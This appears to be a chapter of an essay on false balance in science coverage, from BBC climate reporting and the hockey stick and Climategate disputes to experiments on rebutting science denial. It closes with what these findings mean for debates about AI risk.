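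More recent work on a scientific subject supports Koehler. *Fore! Does forewarning inoculate people against the false balance effect?* (2026) gave 307 people a media report on whether body language reveals lying, as most people believe. The report said that nearly 90 per cent of experts consider such cues unreliable, yet adding three comments from each side still lowered readers' sense of the consensus and their support for policies based on it. Warning readers about the "fake debate" strategy in advance hardly helped. A reporter who wants to convey a consensus should therefore state it plainly, but cannot count on one figure to offset equal numbers of quotations from each side.

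### Changing the rule at the BBC

The BBC has tried for longer than most broadcasters to put this into practice, and has found it difficult. In 2011 the BBC Trust, then its governing body, published a review of the BBC's science coverage by the geneticist Steve Jones. He found the coverage generally good, but said an "over-rigid" idea of impartiality sometimes gave "undue attention to marginal opinion", as Chemistry World reported. Much as the Boykoffs had, he explained that a journalist who is unsure of the facts "may apply balance while describing it as impartiality" (Connor, 2011, *Climate sceptics get too much air-time, BBC told*). Jones wanted programmes to give views "due weight" by telling audiences where most scientists stood while leaving room for real scientific disagreements. He did not extend this to policy, which he called "a legitimate part of the news agenda" (Hunt, 2011, *Does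 Lord Lawson’s think tank ‘cast doubt’ on the science*).

Producers applied the advice unevenly. Carbon Brief's *A quick audit of ‘due weight’ in the BBC’s coverage* (2012) describes how *Newsnight*, the BBC's late-evening news programme, covered research on primates soon after the review. The programme's science editor suggested a discussion between two scientific perspectives instead of the usual "pro" and "anti". In September 2012 *Newsnight* ran a good report on melting Arctic ice, then followed it with a debate between a sceptical Conservative MP and the leader of the Green Party. The BBC had apparently booked them to discuss government policy, but they argued about the science instead, and Carbon Brief called the results very confusing. In 2014 Jones complained that the BBC was still making the same mistakes (Ponsford, *‘BBC News sticking two fingers up to management’*, 2014).

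Refusing to take part did not solve the problem either. In the summer of 2018 BBC Radio Cambridgeshire invited the Green Party campaigner Rupert Read to debate whether climate change was real. Read declined and criticised the BBC in the *Guardian*. The station replaced him with a virologist and held the debate anyway.

In April 2018 the broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, ruled that presenters on Radio 4's *Today* programme had not sufficiently challenged false claims made in August 2017 by Lord Lawson, a former chancellor who chaired a climate-sceptic lobby group. That September the BBC sent its journalists four pages of guidance, which Hickman (2018) published in *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change*. The BBC told them "you do not need a 'denier' to balance the debate", just as they would not need someone to dispute last Saturday's football score. Sceptics could still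 appear, for instance to discuss how fast the climate will change or what governments should do about it, but interviewers had to challenge them and make clear whom they spoke for. The guidance separates fact from policy, as Fleck had wanted, and treats forecasts as more open to argument than the existence of man-made warming.

In 2025 the BBC revised its general editorial guidelines and placed impartiality ahead of accuracy, according to Broadcast. Documentary magazine criticised the change and asked whether everyone's perception of bias would count equally. The new order need not change who gets on air, but it might influence a nervous editor's choice of guests.

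### Is balanced coverage still common?

Balanced stories about the human cause of warming are now much rarer in newspapers. In *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, McAllister, Daly, Boykoff and colleagues (2021) coded coverage from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of the 2,662 articles that took a view on the causes, 2,397 (90 per cent) presented humans as a significant cause, 150 gave equal weight to nature and humans, and 113 denied or played down the human part. Accuracy improved over time, but three historically conservative newspapers were significantly less accurate than the rest: the *Daily Mail* in Britain, the *National Post* in Canada and the *Daily Telegraph* in Australia.

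These figures are not strictly comparable with those of 2004, because the later study included letters and editorials and left out two of the original four papers, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Still, the fall from about half to under 6 per cent is so large that these differences probably do not explain all of it. McAllister and colleagues note that other scholars still often cite the 2004 paper as evidence of how reporters behave now.

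Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, reached a gloomier conclusion by counting how often particular people appeared in the media. They compared 386 prominent contrarians with the 386 most-cited climate scientists across about 100,000 articles. The contrarians appeared in 49 per cent more articles overall, but in 30 mainstream outlets the groups were almost level, with 2,482 articles for the contrarians and 2,463 for the scientists. The contrarians included politicians and business people, and some were on the list because a website that tracks climate disinformation had profiled them, so it is unsurprising that they were often in the news. When the study compared only the 224 contrarians who had published research with the 224 most-cited scientists, the scientists led by 38 per cent in the mainstream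 outlets. The count also does not distinguish articles that treat a contrarian as an authority from those that quote one to correct them.

### When the charge is fair

To accuse a reporter of false balance is to say that they misrepresented what experts think. The accusation is fair only if the dispute is about a question of fact, such as whether humans are warming the planet. Whether to tax carbon is not a question of fact, although Koehler's economists could answer the factual question of whether a tax would cut emissions more cheaply than regulation.

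A charge of false balance also requires knowing how expert opinion divides. Several studies put expert agreement on the human contribution to climate change at about 97 per cent. If the division is unknown or close to even, a reporter who quotes both sides equally does not mislead readers. In Koehler's experiment, opposing comments did little to distort readers' view of a divided panel. The measured division can also depend on who counts as an expert, just as the comparison by Petersen and colleagues came out differently once they removed people who had never published.

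Finally, the experts must have judged the evidence independently. Suppose ten people each have a 70 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question that starts at even odds. If they work separately and all give the same answer, the odds that it is correct are about 4,800 to 1. If nine of them trust the tenth, the odds are only 7 to 3, and a headline that ten experts agree would be true but misleading. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence when one lobby has recruited and trained the dissenters, or when theAI researchers who agree belong to a small field whose members rely heavily on trust and reputation, as ethnographers found in the AI safety community.

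## Climate contrarians who found errors or held office

The contrarians who got half the space in many 1990s news stories seldom told climate scientists anything new. A few others have been harder to dismiss because they had found a real mistake or because a government wanted to act on their conclusions.

### The hockey stick

Thermometer readings go back only about 150 years in most of the world, so scientists estimate earlier temperatures from tree rings, corals, ice cores and other natural records. In 1998 and 1999 Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes combined many such records into a graph of Northern Hemisphere temperatures that eventually covered a thousand years. The line drifts slightly downward for nine centuries and then rises sharply, like a hockey stick lying on its side. The IPCC featured the graph prominently in its 2001 report, and many people took it as proof that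 humans were warming the planet.

Stephen McIntyre, who worked for a mineral exploration company in Toronto, and Ross McKitrick, an economist, went through the data and the computer code. Their main complaint, set out in *Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance* (2005), concerned a single step. Mann's team had condensed 70 North American tree-ring records going back to 1400 into a few curves by principal component analysis, which finds the combination of records that captures most of their variation. The records that vary most therefore get the most weight. Variation is usually measured from each record's average over the whole period, here 1400 to 1980, but Mann's team measured it from the average for 1902 to 1980.

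The unusual baseline gives extra weight to any record shaped like a hockey stick. Suppose a record stands at 0 every year until 1901 and at 1 from 1902 onwards. Its squared departures from its overall average add up to about 68. Measured from its twentieth-century average, they add up to 502, because the five centuries before 1902 now count as far from normal. A record whose twentieth century was like its earlier centuries gets about the same total either way.

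McIntyre and McKitrick then tested the procedure on random numbers. They generated 10,000 sets of 70 artificial records with no underlying trend, in which one year tended to resemble the next, as in real tree rings. They called a curve a hockey stick if its twentieth-century average was at least one standard deviation from its long-term average. The leading curve met that definition more than 99 per cent of the time, compared with about 15 per cent with the usual baseline. In the real data, 15 sites of bristlecone and foxtail pine accounted for 93 per cent of the variance in the leading curve, and some scientists doubted that these trees' recent growth reflected temperature. McIntyre and McKitrick also calculated that the fifteenth-century part of the graph failed its test of statistical significance.

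Mann replied on RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, in a post called *On Yet Another False Claim by McIntyre and McKitrick* (2005). But their claim about the method was true. The oceanographer Peter Huybers checked it with a separate program and found the same bias. His *Comment on “Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance”* (2005) also found that the critics had exaggerated the bias. On their own index of hockey-stick shape, the leading curve scored 1.6 by Mann's method and 0.3 by theirs. It scored 0.8 when Huybers also put all the records on a common scale, which is standard practice. The critics had also left a step out of their significance test, and when Huybers put it back, the fifteenth-century result passed.

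In 2006 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reported on the dispute at a congressman's request in *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years*. The committee's twelve members included John Christy, a climate scientist well known for doubting that warming would be severe. The committee ran its own random-number simulation, agreed that Mann's method "tends to bias the shape" of the result, and advised against using it. It accepted that the graph relied heavily on trees from one region of the western United States for the period before the sixteenth century, and that researchers had underestimated the uncertainty in their published reconstructions. It also told the field to share its data and explain its methods clearly enough for others to reproduce the results.

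Yet the graph hardly changed. The committee noted that other teams had obtained similar curves without principal component analysis. Wahl and Ammann (2007), in *Robustness of the Mann, Bradley, Hughes reconstruction of Northern Hemisphere surface temperatures*, rebuilt the graph in several ways and found that it needed to rise by about 0.05 to 0.10 degrees in the early fifteenth century, compared with twentieth-century warming of about 0.6 degrees. Confidence about the distant past did fall. The committee had high confidence that recent decades were the warmest for 400 years, but called it only "plausible" that they were the warmest for a thousand, and had still less confidence in Mann's claims about the 1990s and the year 1998. The case for human-caused warming did not depend on such reconstructions. A statement to Congress that summer, published by the American climate policy group C2ES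 (2006), called them a "secondary, expendable" part of the evidence.

Both sides said they had won. RealClimate (2006) quoted the committee's finding that later studies supported Mann's basic conclusion. On his blog, Climate Audit, McIntyre wrote in *NAS Panel Excerpts* (2006) that the committee had endorsed his position on the method, and complained in *NAS Panel Report* (2006) that it had promised to look into the choice of the bristlecone pines but had not. Both were right, because RealClimate was writing about the conclusion and McIntyre about the method. Mann and others later published a new reconstruction, *Proxy-based reconstructions of hemispheric and global surface temperature variations* (2008), which used far more data and followed the committee's suggestions.

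So McIntyre and McKitrick, two people from outside the field, improved it, although they were wrong about how much their discovery mattered. Mann hurt his own case by treating their true claim about method as if it were the false claim about climate that many readers drew from it. He could have conceded the error in method, shown how little the graph changed, and spared himself a year and a half of argument. McIntyre and McKitrick could find the fault only because some of the code was on a public server. Outsiders later found faults in a prominent AI forecast whose model was also public.

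### The East Anglia emails

In November 2009, shortly before the Copenhagen climate summit, someone published about a thousand emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia online without permission. The unit, with about 16 people, compiles one of the main records of global land temperature, and sceptics had been asking for its data for years. In 2005 its director, Phil Jones, had asked one sceptic why he should hand the data over "when your aim is to try and find something wrong with it".

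In the leaked messages, Jones asked Mann to delete emails about an IPCC report. In 2004 he had also written that he and a colleague would keep two papers, one by McKitrick and a co-author, out of the next IPCC report "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is". The report discussed both papers anyway. The most notorious message mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in some tree-ring records, which had gone down since about 1960 while thermometer readings went up, a discrepancy that researchers had already discussed in print. For a 1999 graph, Jones had cut those records short and added thermometer readings to the end. Many readers thought the message referred to a decline in temperature.

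The university commissioned two inquiries. Lord Oxburgh's panel examined the science and found no malpractice, though it was surprised that the unit had not worked more closely with statisticians. The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review (2010), led by Sir Muir Russell, a former civil servant, examined the scientists' conduct and concluded that their "rigour and honesty" were not in doubt. It investigated three alleged attempts to subvert peer review and found no evidence of any. It also rejected the charge that the unit's scientists had misused the IPCC process, because they had written the IPCC chapters jointly with many others. But it called the 1999 graph misleading because Jones should have explained what he had done to it. It also found that the unit had consistently failed to be open, and it saw signs that someone might have deleted emails to keep them from being requested later.

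Russell's team also downloaded public temperature records and calculated the trend themselves, and their result matched the unit's. Jones had therefore spent years protecting data that would have supported him, and the secrecy gave his critics a grievance they could not have found in the data. The reviewers wrote that the unit had "helped create the conditions for this campaign" by being unhelpful, according to Times Higher Education's *Opacity of UEA’s actions contributed to Climategate scandal, says Russell report* (2010).

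Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2013), in *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, tried to measure how the affair affected public opinion. They surveyed 2,164 American adults in the autumn of 2008 and another 1,001 at the turn of 2010. Between the two surveys, the share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71 to 57 per cent, and the share who trusted scientists on the subject fell by nine points, to 74 per cent. Only 29 per cent had heard of the emails. About a quarter had followed the story at least a little, and 53 per cent of these, or some 13 per cent of all adults, said it had lowered their trust in climate scientists. Among those who had followed the story, 80 per cent of conservatives reported less trust, compared with only 9 per cent of liberals.

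These answers are weaker evidence than they look. People are poor judges of what changed their minds, and somebody who had never trusted climate scientists could still say that the emails had lowered their trust. The answers also come from fewer than 300 people. Gallup had already found belief in warming declining in the spring of 2009, months before the leak, and the country was in a deep recession, which tends to push other worries aside. Leiserowitz and colleagues discuss these rival explanations but still think that the emails deepened the decline. By May 2011 trust in scientists stood at 76 per cent. The leak seems to have done real but limited damage, mainly among people who already doubted the science.

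### A doubter redoes the analysis

Russell's team complained that many of the unit's critics had never tried to produce a better answer. Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, was already trying to do so. He had publicised McIntyre and McKitrick's finding in a magazine column in 2004, and he thought earlier studies had problems serious enough to cast doubt on whether the world was warming. In 2010 he and his daughter Elizabeth founded Berkeley Earth to build a new temperature record. Their donors included a foundation of Charles Koch, whose company refines oil.

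Muller's team used several times as many weather stations as earlier groups and tested the sceptics' main complaints one at a time: that cities had grown up around the thermometers, that the stations were in bad places, and that scientists had picked the stations that suited them. None of these made much difference to the results. In October 2011 the team announced that the land had warmed by about 0.9 degrees since the 1950s, close to what the existing records showed. The next summer Muller described himself in the *New York Times* as a converted sceptic and wrote that humans were almost entirely the cause of the warming. His evidence for the human cause was weaker. It came largely from how well a curve based on carbon dioxide and volcanic eruptions fitted the temperatures, and even scientists who agreed with his conclusion thought he needed more evidence.

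Muller persuaded himself but not Anthony Watts, the best-known critic of the weather stations. Watts, a former television weatherman who ran a popular sceptical blog, had written in March 2011 that he would accept whatever the project found, "even if it proves my premise wrong". When the results came out, he objected that Muller had announced them before peer review and had analysed the wrong span of years. The complaint about peer review was reasonable, but journals later published the work and Watts remained a sceptic. Judith Curry, a climatologist on the team, accepted the temperature record but declined to put her name to the paper on causes. Most climate scientists said that Muller had found what they already knew. Nobody seems to have measured whether the wider public took much notice.

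Even so, the project was worth doing. Scientists still use Berkeley Earth's record, and anyone who suspects the East Anglia unit of bias can check the unit's record against it. Muller was a sceptic rather than a denier, and he remained sceptical on other points. He wrote in the same article that much of what people blamed on climate change was speculative or exaggerated.

### The Energy Department's report

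McKitrick, Christy and Curry worked together in 2025, this time for the American government. The Trump administration wanted to repeal the Environmental Protection Agency's 2009 "endangerment finding", which formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare and was the legal basis for the agency's climate rules. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, chose the three of them, with the physicist Steven Koonin and the meteorologist Roy Spencer, to review the science. He picked them soon after the White House had dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026).

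Their report, released in July, argued that greenhouse gases were probably doing less harm to the American climate than many scientists believe, as S&P Global reported in *Environmental groups challenge climate study used to justify endangerment finding repeal* (2025). The agency drew on it in proposing the repeal. One of the report's less eccentric objections was that researchers rely too much on a scenario in which emissions grow implausibly fast. A number of mainstream climate scientists had made the same complaint.

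Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University and Robert Kopp of Rutgers University organised a reply by more than 85 scientists. They divided the report among specialists, went through it point by point, and within about five weeks wrote some 450 pages, roughly three times the length of the original. According to Dessler (2026) in *The Fix is Still In*, they mainly found that the five had quoted selectively, left out contrary results, and made simple mistakes because they did not understand parts of the science.

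Eugenie Scott had advised biologists not to take on this kind of work in front of a hall full of creationists, but the scientists had practical reasons for doing it here. Ignoring the five would not have denied them standing, because their report already carried a government department's name. They were also about to influence policy. An American agency that proposes a rule must invite public comments and respond to the important ones, and judges who later review the rule look at that record. If nobody had answered the report in detail, the agency could have cited it as undisputed evidence. The exchange was also in writing, as Scott had recommended.

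The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine paid for a fresh review of the evidence accumulated since 2009 instead of going through the five scientists' report line by line. In September 2025 they concluded that the original finding had been right and that the evidence for harm was now "beyond scientific dispute". A judge or legislator who would never open a 450-page rebuttal could read that conclusion in a minute, though anyone who wanted to know what was wrong with a particular graph still needed the rebuttal.

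Two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued over the way Wright had set up the group. Federal law requires official advisory committees to hold public meetings and represent a balance of views. The five had met in secret at least 18 times, according to *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules*, a summary by the Society of Environmental Journalists. The department disbanded the group, and the government eventually stopped contesting that it had broken the law. Judge William Young then ordered it to hand over the group's records, E&E News reported in *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*. On 30 January 2026 he ruled that the violations were "established as a matter of law", as quoted in the fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law*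 (2026). One of the fund's lawyers, speaking for the side that had sued, told the reporter Lisa Friedman that the released emails showed political appointees passing instructions to the researchers. The judge ruled on how the government had formed the group, not on whether its science was sound.

Officials still used the report and got what they wanted. The Environmental Protection Agency repealed the endangerment finding in February 2026, arguing mainly that it had never had the legal power to make such rules. Days after Young's ruling, Florida's government cited the report to question the "so-called climate crisis" while trying to cut local spending (Aton and Waldman, *Florida DOGE embraces Trump's disputed climate report*, 2026). By July, a critic of mainstream climate science was running the office that produces the National Climate Assessment (Waldman, *The administration has a new climate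 change office*, 2026). Some of the dismissed authors have continued the assessment outside government (SEJ, *After Trump Scraps Key Climate Report, Scientists Plow Ahead Anyway*, 2026).

In November 2026 Dessler wrote that one of the five had told him they had a revised report that responded to the criticism. He said scientists would consider it a "sham" unless the authors answered their reviewers as peer review requires, and predicted that they would not, because the original was "fossil-fuel propaganda". People who have received a point-by-point answer can reasonably be asked to give one in return. But Dessler condemned the revised report before seeing it, and McIntyre's case shows that people with a bad overall argument can still be right about a detail.

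### Whether the pressure changed the science

Scientists who spend years answering contrarians may also start to think in the contrarians' terms. The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky, the historian Naomi Oreskes and three colleagues argued in *Seepage* (2015) that this had happened in climate science. Their example was the supposed "pause" in global warming. Surface temperatures rose slowly for some years after the exceptionally hot year of 1998, and contrarians announced that warming had stopped. Climate scientists rejected this but began to write papers explaining the "pause" or "hiatus". *Seepage* argued that they had thereby accepted a misleading description of an ordinary fluctuation and made their own findings sound weaker than they were.

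They suggested three psychological causes. Scientists whom critics call alarmist may become overcautious to avoid confirming the stereotype. A loud minority can make people overestimate how many others share its doubts. And people tend to believe that propaganda sways everyone except themselves, so they do not notice when it affects them.

Richard Betts, a climate scientist at Britain's Met Office, replied that researchers had been studying how temperatures vary from decade to decade long before contrarians took up the subject. John Fyfe and ten colleagues went further in *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown* (2016), arguing that warming really had slowed for a time, largely because of natural changes in the Pacific Ocean, and that explaining why had improved the science. One of the ten was Michael Mann, who had fought contrarians for longer than almost anyone and so was unlikely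 to have absorbed their views.

Lewandowsky and colleagues could answer that their theory covers Mann too, since they said the effect could reach scientists who were rebutting the contrarians. But this makes the theory hard to test, because a scientist's interest in the slowdown and a denial of having felt pressure could both count as evidence of pressure. A later experiment by Lewandowsky, James Risbey and Oreskes avoids part of this problem. They gave economists the global temperature record, labelled as figures for world agricultural output, and asked about the claim that growth had stopped. The economists mostly judged the claim misleading. This shows how the same numbers look to people who have no reason to fear being called alarmist, though it does not show why climate scientists wrote about a pause. AI risk researchers, who are often called alarmist, could test some of their own data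 in the same way.

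## Experiments on answering, staying silent and admitting doubt

The biologists who boycotted the Kansas hearings and the climate scientists who wrote 450 pages against the Energy Department's report had to judge from experience how audiences would react. Psychologists have more carefully compared answering with staying silent, by showing similar audiences the same attack on science and varying only the reply.

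### When nobody answers

Schmid and Betsch's *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (2019) reports six online experiments with 1,773 participants in Germany and the United States. Five were about vaccination and one about climate change. Before and after hearing or reading a discussion, participants rated how good an idea it was to get vaccinated, or to act against climate change, and whether they intended to do it. The vaccine was for "dysomeria", an invented disease. In one version, a science denier argued that nobody could expect people to accept a vaccine that was not 100 per cent safe.

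Participants were then randomly assigned to four groups. One group got no reply, because the scientist was absent. Another got a topic rebuttal, in which the scientist gave facts about the vaccine's safety. A third got a technique rebuttal, in which the scientist explained that the denier was demanding the impossible, since no medical product is entirely safe, not even aspirin. The last group got both rebuttals.

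Schmid and Betsch pooled the results using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of people's scores), with a slight correction for small samples. If g is 0.5, the average person in the higher group scores above about 69 per cent of the lower group. The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Attitude | Intention |
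|---|---|---|
| After the discussion, compared with before | −0.32 (−0.46 to −0.17) | −0.21 (−0.35 to −0.08) |
| Scientist replied, compared with scientist absent | 0.49 (0.37 to 0.60) | 0.57 (0.46 to 0.68) |
| Topic rebuttal, compared with none | 0.21 (0.04 to 0.38) | 0.33 (0.24 to 0.43) |
| Technique rebuttal, compared with none | 0.31 (0.22 to 0.41) | 0.31 (0.20 to 0.42) |
| Both rebuttals, compared with one | 0.14 (−0.04 to 0.32) | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) |

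The denier did the most harm when nobody replied, and either kind of reply helped. The figures for the separate rebuttals look smaller than the figure for any reply because the people who heard no facts, for example, included some whom the technique rebuttal had already helped. Using both rebuttals had no clear advantage over using one, though the intervals don't rule out a small advantage.

Some earlier studies had suggested that correcting people can make them hold a false belief more firmly. Schmid and Betsch found no sign of this, even among American conservatives. Replying to the denier reduced his influence by roughly 14 points out of 100 among conservatives and 5 to 7 points among liberals, perhaps because he had influenced conservatives more to begin with. However, Schmid and Betsch had not designed the experiments to compare such groups, and they called these results only suggestive.

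The individual experiments had less clear-cut results than the pooled figures. In the second, facts alone made no clear difference. In the climate experiment, the denier lowered people's opinion of acting against climate change but did not clearly change what they intended to do. The sixth experiment had more than half of all participants. The pooled figures also describe the views people gave straight after the discussion, which may not last or affect what they do.

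It is also unclear why technique rebuttal works. In the first two experiments, participants who heard it rated the denier about as persuasive as other participants did, which counts against the obvious explanation that people find an argument weaker once they see through its trick. Wording may matter too. In the third experiment, the scientist ended the technique rebuttal by calling the denier's claims "not tenable". The rebuttal worked less well than before, and participants who heard only that rebuttal thought worse of the scientist's character. Schmid and Betsch suspected the sentence had sounded too dismissive and dropped it.

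Even when a scientist replied, audiences usually ended up less favourable to vaccination than before, so a reply limited the damage without undoing it. The denier always had an audience in these experiments, so they measured the effect of a scientist staying away from an event that goes ahead anyway. They could not show whether a refusal would have stopped the event, and Schmid and Betsch wrote that refusing is better if it would. They also could not test the claim by Dawkins and Scott that a scientist's presence makes creationism look respectable and draws a crowd, because the researchers had recruited the audience themselves. The results apply better to Radio Cambridgeshire's climate debate, which went ahead without Rupert Read, than to an event that depends on a famous scientist agreeing to come.

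### Silence on stage, and rudeness online

Schmid tested replies again in two later sets of experiments. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 German students a mock television discussion about the dysomeria vaccine. This time the scientists were always present, but in half of the versions they said nothing. As before, replying reduced the damage. Inviting five scientists and one denier, instead of three of each, made no reliable difference, even when all of them spoke, so producers cannot correct a false balance just by inviting more scientists.

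Among students who read a short explanation of false balance before the programme, the denier did less harm on most measures, whether or not a scientist replied. A similar warning hardly helped in the 2026 experiment on body language and lying, but that experiment measured what readers thought experts believed, while the students reported their own views on vaccination.

In *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, Schmid and Werner (2023) had 3,226 Americans read invented social media exchanges about vaccines or genetically modified food. In some versions, the denier or the defender of science swore, insulted the other and wrote words in capitals. In the third experiment, a polite rebuttal improved attitudes to vaccination by 0.41 standard deviations compared with no reply, and a hostile one by 0.32. This difference was small enough to be due to chance.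 However, readers thought hostile writers were less competent, which may matter to a researcher who needs the same readers to listen again.

These results are consistent with those of 2019, but Schmid helped write all three papers and reused much of the material. A replication by an independent team, with different arguments, would be stronger evidence.

### Warning people in advance

Before a denier speaks, scientists can also show the audience a weakened form of the misleading argument and explain what is wrong with it. Psychologists call this inoculation, by analogy with vaccines. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) reports two experiments that tested this on misinformation about climate change.

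In the first experiment, 714 Americans estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Those who had read nothing beforehand estimated 69 per cent on average. Reading a news article that set mainstream scientists against contrarians lowered the average to 64 per cent, a barely statistically significant drop. Participants who read how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate to confuse the public, and then read the same article, estimated 70 per cent. Telling people before they read the article that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree raised the average to 86 per cent.

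The second experiment used a real piece of misinformation, a petition against the idea of harmful man-made warming. It had more than 31,000 signatures, but anyone with a bachelor's degree in science could sign it, and over 99 per cent of the signatories had no expertise in climate. Some of the 392 participants first read an explanation that didn't mention the petition but described an old advertisement in which 20,679 physicians vouched for a brand of cigarette. On average, neither the petition nor the explanation had an effect clearly distinguishable from chance. The petition did sway strong supporters of free markets, but the explanation prevented this. Inoculation therefore seems to help the people most open to the misleading argument, a narrower finding than the paper's title suggests.

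In the first experiment, inoculation also had the side effect of lowering trust in scientists who reject the consensus. That is useful if they are wrong, but the warning described a general tactic and gave no information about whether any particular dissenter's criticism was valid. Someone taught to distrust critics without the right credentials might well have ignored Stephen McIntyre, who was right about the flaw in Mann's method.

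### Telling people that experts agree

Climate campaigners have long told the public that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree. Sander van der Linden and three colleagues argued in 2015 that perceived agreement is a "gateway belief". In their account, people who learn that scientists agree become surer that the climate is changing and more worried about it, and then more willing to support action. Most of the 1,104 participants in their experiment saw one of ten versions of the 97 per cent message, while a control group of 115 saw unrelated material. The message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 percentage points more than the unrelated material did.

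Dan Kahan, who studies how group loyalties affect people's views of science, reanalysed the data in *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* (2017). He pointed out that van der Linden's team had reported changes in the other beliefs without comparing the two groups. When he compared their answers after the message, support for action differed by only 2.5 points out of 100, and belief that the climate is changing by 1.3. Either difference could easily be due to chance. He also criticised the team's statistical model, which linked the message directly only to perceived agreement. The links from perceived agreement to worry and support were correlations, and people who think scientists agree may also be more worried for some other reason.

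Members of the original team replied in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* They argued that Kahan should have compared how much each person changed, which is a more sensitive test because people's views differed widely before the experiment. On this test the message did increase worry and the belief that humans are the cause, but its effects on belief in climate change itself and on support for action remained uncertain. They blamed the small control group and cited a replication with 6,301 people, split evenly between the message and control groups, in which the message affected every measure. Kahan objected that trivial differences can be statistically significant in a sample that large.

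Kahan was right that the 2015 paper had not established its claim about support for action. The replication is better evidence that some effect exists, but that doesn't show the effect is large enough to matter politically. It is easier to change people's minds about what scientists think than about what governments should do. In Cook and colleagues' first experiment, a consensus statement raised estimates of scientific agreement by 23 points, but its effect on people's own acceptance of human-caused warming was too small to rule out chance. Kahan also cites an American study in which a consensus message made people surer that humans were warming the climate but did not increase support for policies to reduce warming. The change in belief had faded six months later.

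### Admitting doubt

Scientists often worry that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, with five experiments and 5,780 participants, some of them readers of the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figures were. People who were told about the uncertainty noticed it, but they trusted the figures and the source only a little less. Trust fell mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words, for instance that the true figure might be higher or lower. A numerical range reduced trust less, perhaps because it shows readers how wrong the figure could be.

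In *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists and their research*, Jonah Koetke and colleagues (2024) studied intellectual humility, which means recognising that one's knowledge is limited and that one may be wrong. In several of their five studies, which had 2,034 participants in total, people read about a scientist described as either high or low in intellectual humility. They trusted the humble scientist more and were more willing to believe the research. Because the comparison was with a scientist who lacked humility, some of the difference may reflect a dislike of arrogance.

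Both studies suggest that conceding the flaw in his method would have been less risky for Mann than he may have feared. But participants did not see an opponent exploit the admission, as McIntyre's supporters surely would have. The results therefore don't show how much trust a scientist keeps when a critic quotes the concession without the rest of the sentence.

### How the public sees AI scientists

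Trust also depends on the field. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared American adults' opinions of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. On a scale from 1 to 5, AI scientists scored 2.97 for trustworthiness in February 2025. Scientists in general scored 3.56 in the same survey, and climate scientists had scored 3.62 in November 2023. The gap was smaller for competence, where AI scientists scored 3.65 and climate scientists 3.83. AI scientists' lowest score, 2.33, was for avoiding unintended consequences.

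People's politics had much less to do with their view of AI scientists than with their view of climate scientists. On the overall score, liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, but the gap for AI scientists was only 0.28, down from 0.48 a year earlier. A spring 2026 survey of 1,330 Americans by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found similar agreement about AI itself. Only 17 per cent expected it to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, and majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate it.

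These surveys did not ask about AI risk researchers. People who hear "AI scientist" may picture someone building chatbots. The main complaint against AI scientists is also close to what AI risk researchers say. Distrust of AI scientists could therefore make people more willing to listen to AI risk researchers, or it could extend to everyone who works on AI.

A scientist's employer may affect public trust as much as the subject they study. Research Agenda's *Data* (2026) reports a King's College London survey of 4,262 British adults, in which 63 per cent rated their trust in scientists in general at seven out of ten or higher. The share was 54 per cent for climate scientists and 34 per cent for scientists at private companies. Trust depended more on whether people thought scientists were on their side than on whether they thought scientists were experts. An AI risk researcher employed by an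 AI company therefore starts at a disadvantage that better arguments may not remove.

### What carries over to AI risk

None of these experiments tested replies to people who doubt AI risk. Leaving an attack unanswered probably does harm in that debate too, because the harm does not seem to depend on the subject. It may not depend on who is right either. Participants could not look up the disease, which was invented, so they had only the two speakers to go on, and a fluent reply from someone who was wrong might have persuaded them just as much. With a real vaccine, a reply that persuades people also leaves them better informed. AI risk researchers cannot assume the same of a persuasive reply about extinction, so winning over an audience is a poor measure of whether they have answered a critic well.

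In the vaccine discussion, the scientist could say that the evidence was clear. An AI risk researcher asked about extinction has no settled finding to cite and has to offer arguments, which the audience may reasonably find unconvincing.

Technique rebuttal is fair only if the critic is using the technique. A critic who rejects all precautions until catastrophe is certain is demanding the impossible, and a researcher can point this out without calling them a denier. But asking what evidence would count against the theory is an ordinary scientific request. Critics can also use technique rebuttal themselves. The vaccine denier wanted proof of complete safety, and an AI company could say that people who want proof of safety before it releases a model are doing the same. A scientist can answer the vaccine denier by comparing the measured risks of the vaccine and the disease. Nobody has such measurements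 for AI systems much more capable than people, so both sides would have to argue about how much evidence of safety is enough.

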